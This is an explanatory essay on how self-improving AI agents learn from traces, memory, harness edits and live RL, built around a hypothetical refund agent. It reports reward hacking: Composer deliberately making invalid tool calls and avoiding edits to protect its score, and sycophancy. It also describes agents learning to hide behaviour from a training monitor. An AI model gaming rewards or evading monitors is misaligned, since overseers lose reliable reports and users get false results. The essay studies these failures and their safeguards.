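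In one comparison, the best harness reached 56.7% when the coding agent could read full traces, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries. Teams that hope to automate repairs therefore have another reason to keep complete traces.

### Model weights

Cursor first trained its code-completion model on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar process for Composer, the company's coding model:

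1. Users work with the current version, and software turns their responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
3. The company runs the new version on its tests, to look for anything that has become worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

One cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but they come from real use, while the results for notes, prompts and harness code come from benchmarks.

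### AdaMAST: a list of failure kinds from an agent's own traces

Most of these methods explain each failure from scratch. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, instead have a program build a reusable list of failure kinds for each system. Their method, AdaMAST, works as follows:

1. Models study a sample of traces to learn the subject matter, the roles of any separate agents, and recurring patterns such as loops and refusals.
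2. They propose failure kinds in three groups: problems with the whole system, with a particular role, and with the subject matter.
3. They merge duplicates and discard kinds that the traces don't support.
4. Four LLM annotators independently label five traces that the program had set aside, then discuss their labels. If they don't agree well enough, or the list leaves too many failures uncovered, the program edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds.
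5. When the system changes, the program can use recent traces to add, merge or relabel kinds.

The required level of agreement is a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators agree on 90% of labels and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

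This test shows that the annotators use the list consistently, but the list could still be wrong. If all four annotators passed every merged-account run as faultless, they would agree perfectly, and the shop would get an approved list that omits this failure.

To check correctness, Cemri and colleagues used 117 traces from the TRAIL benchmark that human experts had labelled. The same panel of four models labelled them with AdaMAST's list and with the benchmark's hand-made list of 20 kinds of failure. For broad areas such as reasoning and planning, kappa with the experts was 0.682 using AdaMAST's list and 0.516 using the hand-made one. For individual kinds of failure, agreement was only about 0.34, even with a more careful procedure. The 0.682 comes from counting a failure if any one of the four models reported it, and requiring two lowers it to 0.500.

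Lists of failure types for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14. Overlap is the number of types on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 20 with five types in common would score about 0.14. Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed list can't cover every system. That is plausible, but two lists made separately for the same system would probably differ too, so the domains may not account for all of the difference. When the researchers compared broader families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50.

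They also tested whether such a list helps an agent while it works. Two coding agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, had to fix bugs in real software. At certain points the agent paused, checked its recent steps and repaired any problems it found. The versions of each agent differed in what guided this check:

| What guided the check | SWE-agent, one run of 50 tasks | Claude Code, three runs of 50 tasks |
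|---|---|---|
| No added check | 25 (50%) | 96 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 (60%) | – |
| Fixed list of 14 failure kinds | 34 (68%) | 101 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST's list | 35 (70%) | 106 (70.7%) |

For SWE-agent, the two-point gap between AdaMAST's list and the fixed list is one task, and a second run could easily reverse it. The agent solved five more tasks with AdaMAST's list than with free-text reflection, but even if the list had gained those five and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. The ten-task gain over no added check is more convincing, but free-text reflection produced half of it. On Claude Code, the list mostly made the agent more reliable at tasks it had already solved occasionally.

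AdaMAST also improved automatic searches for better agent designs on five benchmarks. On the largest, with 655 maths problems, the final design solved 91.9%, compared with 87.9% when free-form reflection guided the search and 89.5% when the fixed list did. The format of the feedback seems to matter little. In a small test with the same diagnoses, the average score was 61.1% with a prose summary and 56.7% with AdaMAST's structured codes, a difference within the variation between runs. The main advantage of a list is that a team can build it once and use it for several purposes.

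These results all come from benchmarks, where the researchers could check whether each task had succeeded, but the shop has no such check for its refund replies.

### When a silent failure counts as a success

Suppose the shop adds a system like ACE to its refund agent and counts a run as a success if the customer doesn't write again within a week. As before, assume that a third of the merged-account customers write again, compared with 5% of the others. Of the 300 customers a day whose order list comes back empty, about 277 won't write again, including 20 with merged accounts. The measured success rate would be 92%, and the system might store this note: "If the lookup returns an empty list, tell the customer there are no orders and close the request."

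The note is correct for 270 of the 300 customers, but it would discourage the agent from asking a doubtful customer for an email address, which the agent may sometimes have done. A search over prompts or harness code could remove a second lookup, because the lookup takes time and rarely changes the outcome. Training the weights on these runs would reinforce the false reply 20 times a day.

The closest evidence comes from *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents tasks that the same models had already failed three times. The agents learned only from their failed runs, without being told that the runs had failed. The researchers read the resulting lessons and found that 20% to 44% of them, depending on the model, method and benchmark, credited something that had contributed to the failure as good practice.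 One recommended an exhaustive search that had wasted the agent's budget. The researchers chose an unusually hard setting, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

Agents in the same study improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful runs than from failures. For this comparison, the researchers chose tasks that the models had solved three times according to the benchmark's own check. If the shop taught its agent from seemingly successful runs without such a check, the examples would include merged-account runs.

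An automatic system could still fix the merged-account failure without anyone understanding it. Customers with an empty order list write again more often than others, so a version of the agent that searched by name would receive fewer repeat messages and could win an A/B test. This works only if the failure affects the score and some version of the agent happens to avoid it.

The shop would do better to record "no orders" replies as unknown until an independent check confirms them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a similar proposal to attach a verifier's result to each stored run, so that a system can avoid reusing runs that succeeded by accident. If staff picked ten of the 300 customers at random and searched for them by name, they would have a 65% chance of finding a merged account on the first day.

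### Changes that break other cases

A change can raise the average score and still make some cases worse. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared original and automatically improved harnesses over many attempts at the same tasks. On 100 legal cases, the improved harness raised single-attempt accuracy by 25 percentage points. Over 64 attempts, it solved seven cases that the original never solved, but failed every time on four that the original solved at least once. Gains can also come mostly from easy tasks. On the hard questions of a benchmark that requires combining several documents, the original harness solved 71% within 128 attempts, and two improved harnesses solved 71% and 73%.

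One safeguard, described in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is to make the program record predictions of which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. The next round compares the predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work. The program can't alter the verifier or switch to a stronger model, which would be easy ways to raise the score without improving the harness.

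Ten rounds raised the success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. The program reliably predicted what its changes would fix but was poor at predicting what they would break, so the shop would still need to rerun its regression tests after every change.

The 77.0% comes from the same 89 tasks that the program used to improve the harness. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites earlier research warning that this kind of overlap can exaggerate the improvement. On 500 tasks from a different benchmark, success rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks. The improved harness also helped three other families of models, but again on the original 89 tasks.

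### Wrong lessons that stay in memory

A mistake in an agent's memory can keep the agent from discovering that the memory is wrong. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with a note in its memory file that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased that note, the agent built significantly taller towers. The refund agent could get stuck in the same way. If it has a note that an empty list is conclusive, it won't search by name, and its traces will never contain the orders that would prove the note wrong.

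In *Hippo* (2026), agents that kept adding lessons without merging or revising them eventually did worse than agents with no memory.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each lesson before storing it. A lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to verify that. By default, the system tries the lesson on eight tasks where it should help, 16 similar-looking tasks that might show it is too broad, and 16 that the agent already solves. If the lesson helps overall but fails on an identifiable group of cases, the system can narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again.

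In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Of the rejected lessons, 101 had helped enough on the target tasks to qualify, but they failed an average of 23% of the tests that check whether a lesson is too broad. Overall, 3.6% of stored lessons proved harmful, compared with 10.6% without those tests.

The method depends on a reliable way to check the results. When Tang and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide which lessons to store, the agent's average score on AppWorld fell from 78.8% to 74.1%. At the shop, the note about empty lists would probably pass unless one of the test cases involved a merged account and the verifier knew about the missing orders. There are also few tests, so a lesson that passes all 16 tests for being too broad could still fail in up to 17% of such cases.

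The shop should store each note with the runs it came from. When someone discovers the merged accounts, engineers can find and delete any notes that came from the 900 false replies. They can't delete a habit from a model's weights as precisely, so they would have to return to an earlier version or retrain the model.

### Rewards that miss what the team wants

An agent can also learn to earn rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

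In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits had begun to fall, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. This is reasonable when users can recognise a bad result and will complain about it. But users may also reward the wrong thing. In an A/B test, people seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. If the shop trained its refund agent on customer satisfaction, the agent could learn to approve refunds that the rules don't allow. The existing cap would keep it from refunding more than the purchase price, but it could still refund a kettle two years late.

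Training an agent against a monitor carries a different risk. If the shop penalises every run that its monitor flags, the agent may learn to hide what the monitor looks for instead of stopping the bad behaviour. Suppose the agent writes a note whenever a customer's description of a purchase conflicts with the lookup, and the monitor flags those notes. The agent could avoid the penalty by not writing them. Flags would then fall to zero, but customers with merged accounts would still get the same false reply.

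The shop can reduce this risk by keeping a second monitor and some human review out of the training. If the training monitor flags fewer runs but the other checks find as many bad runs as before, the agent has probably learned to avoid detection. This works only if the other checks use different evidence from the training monitor, such as the results of a search for the customer's orders by name.
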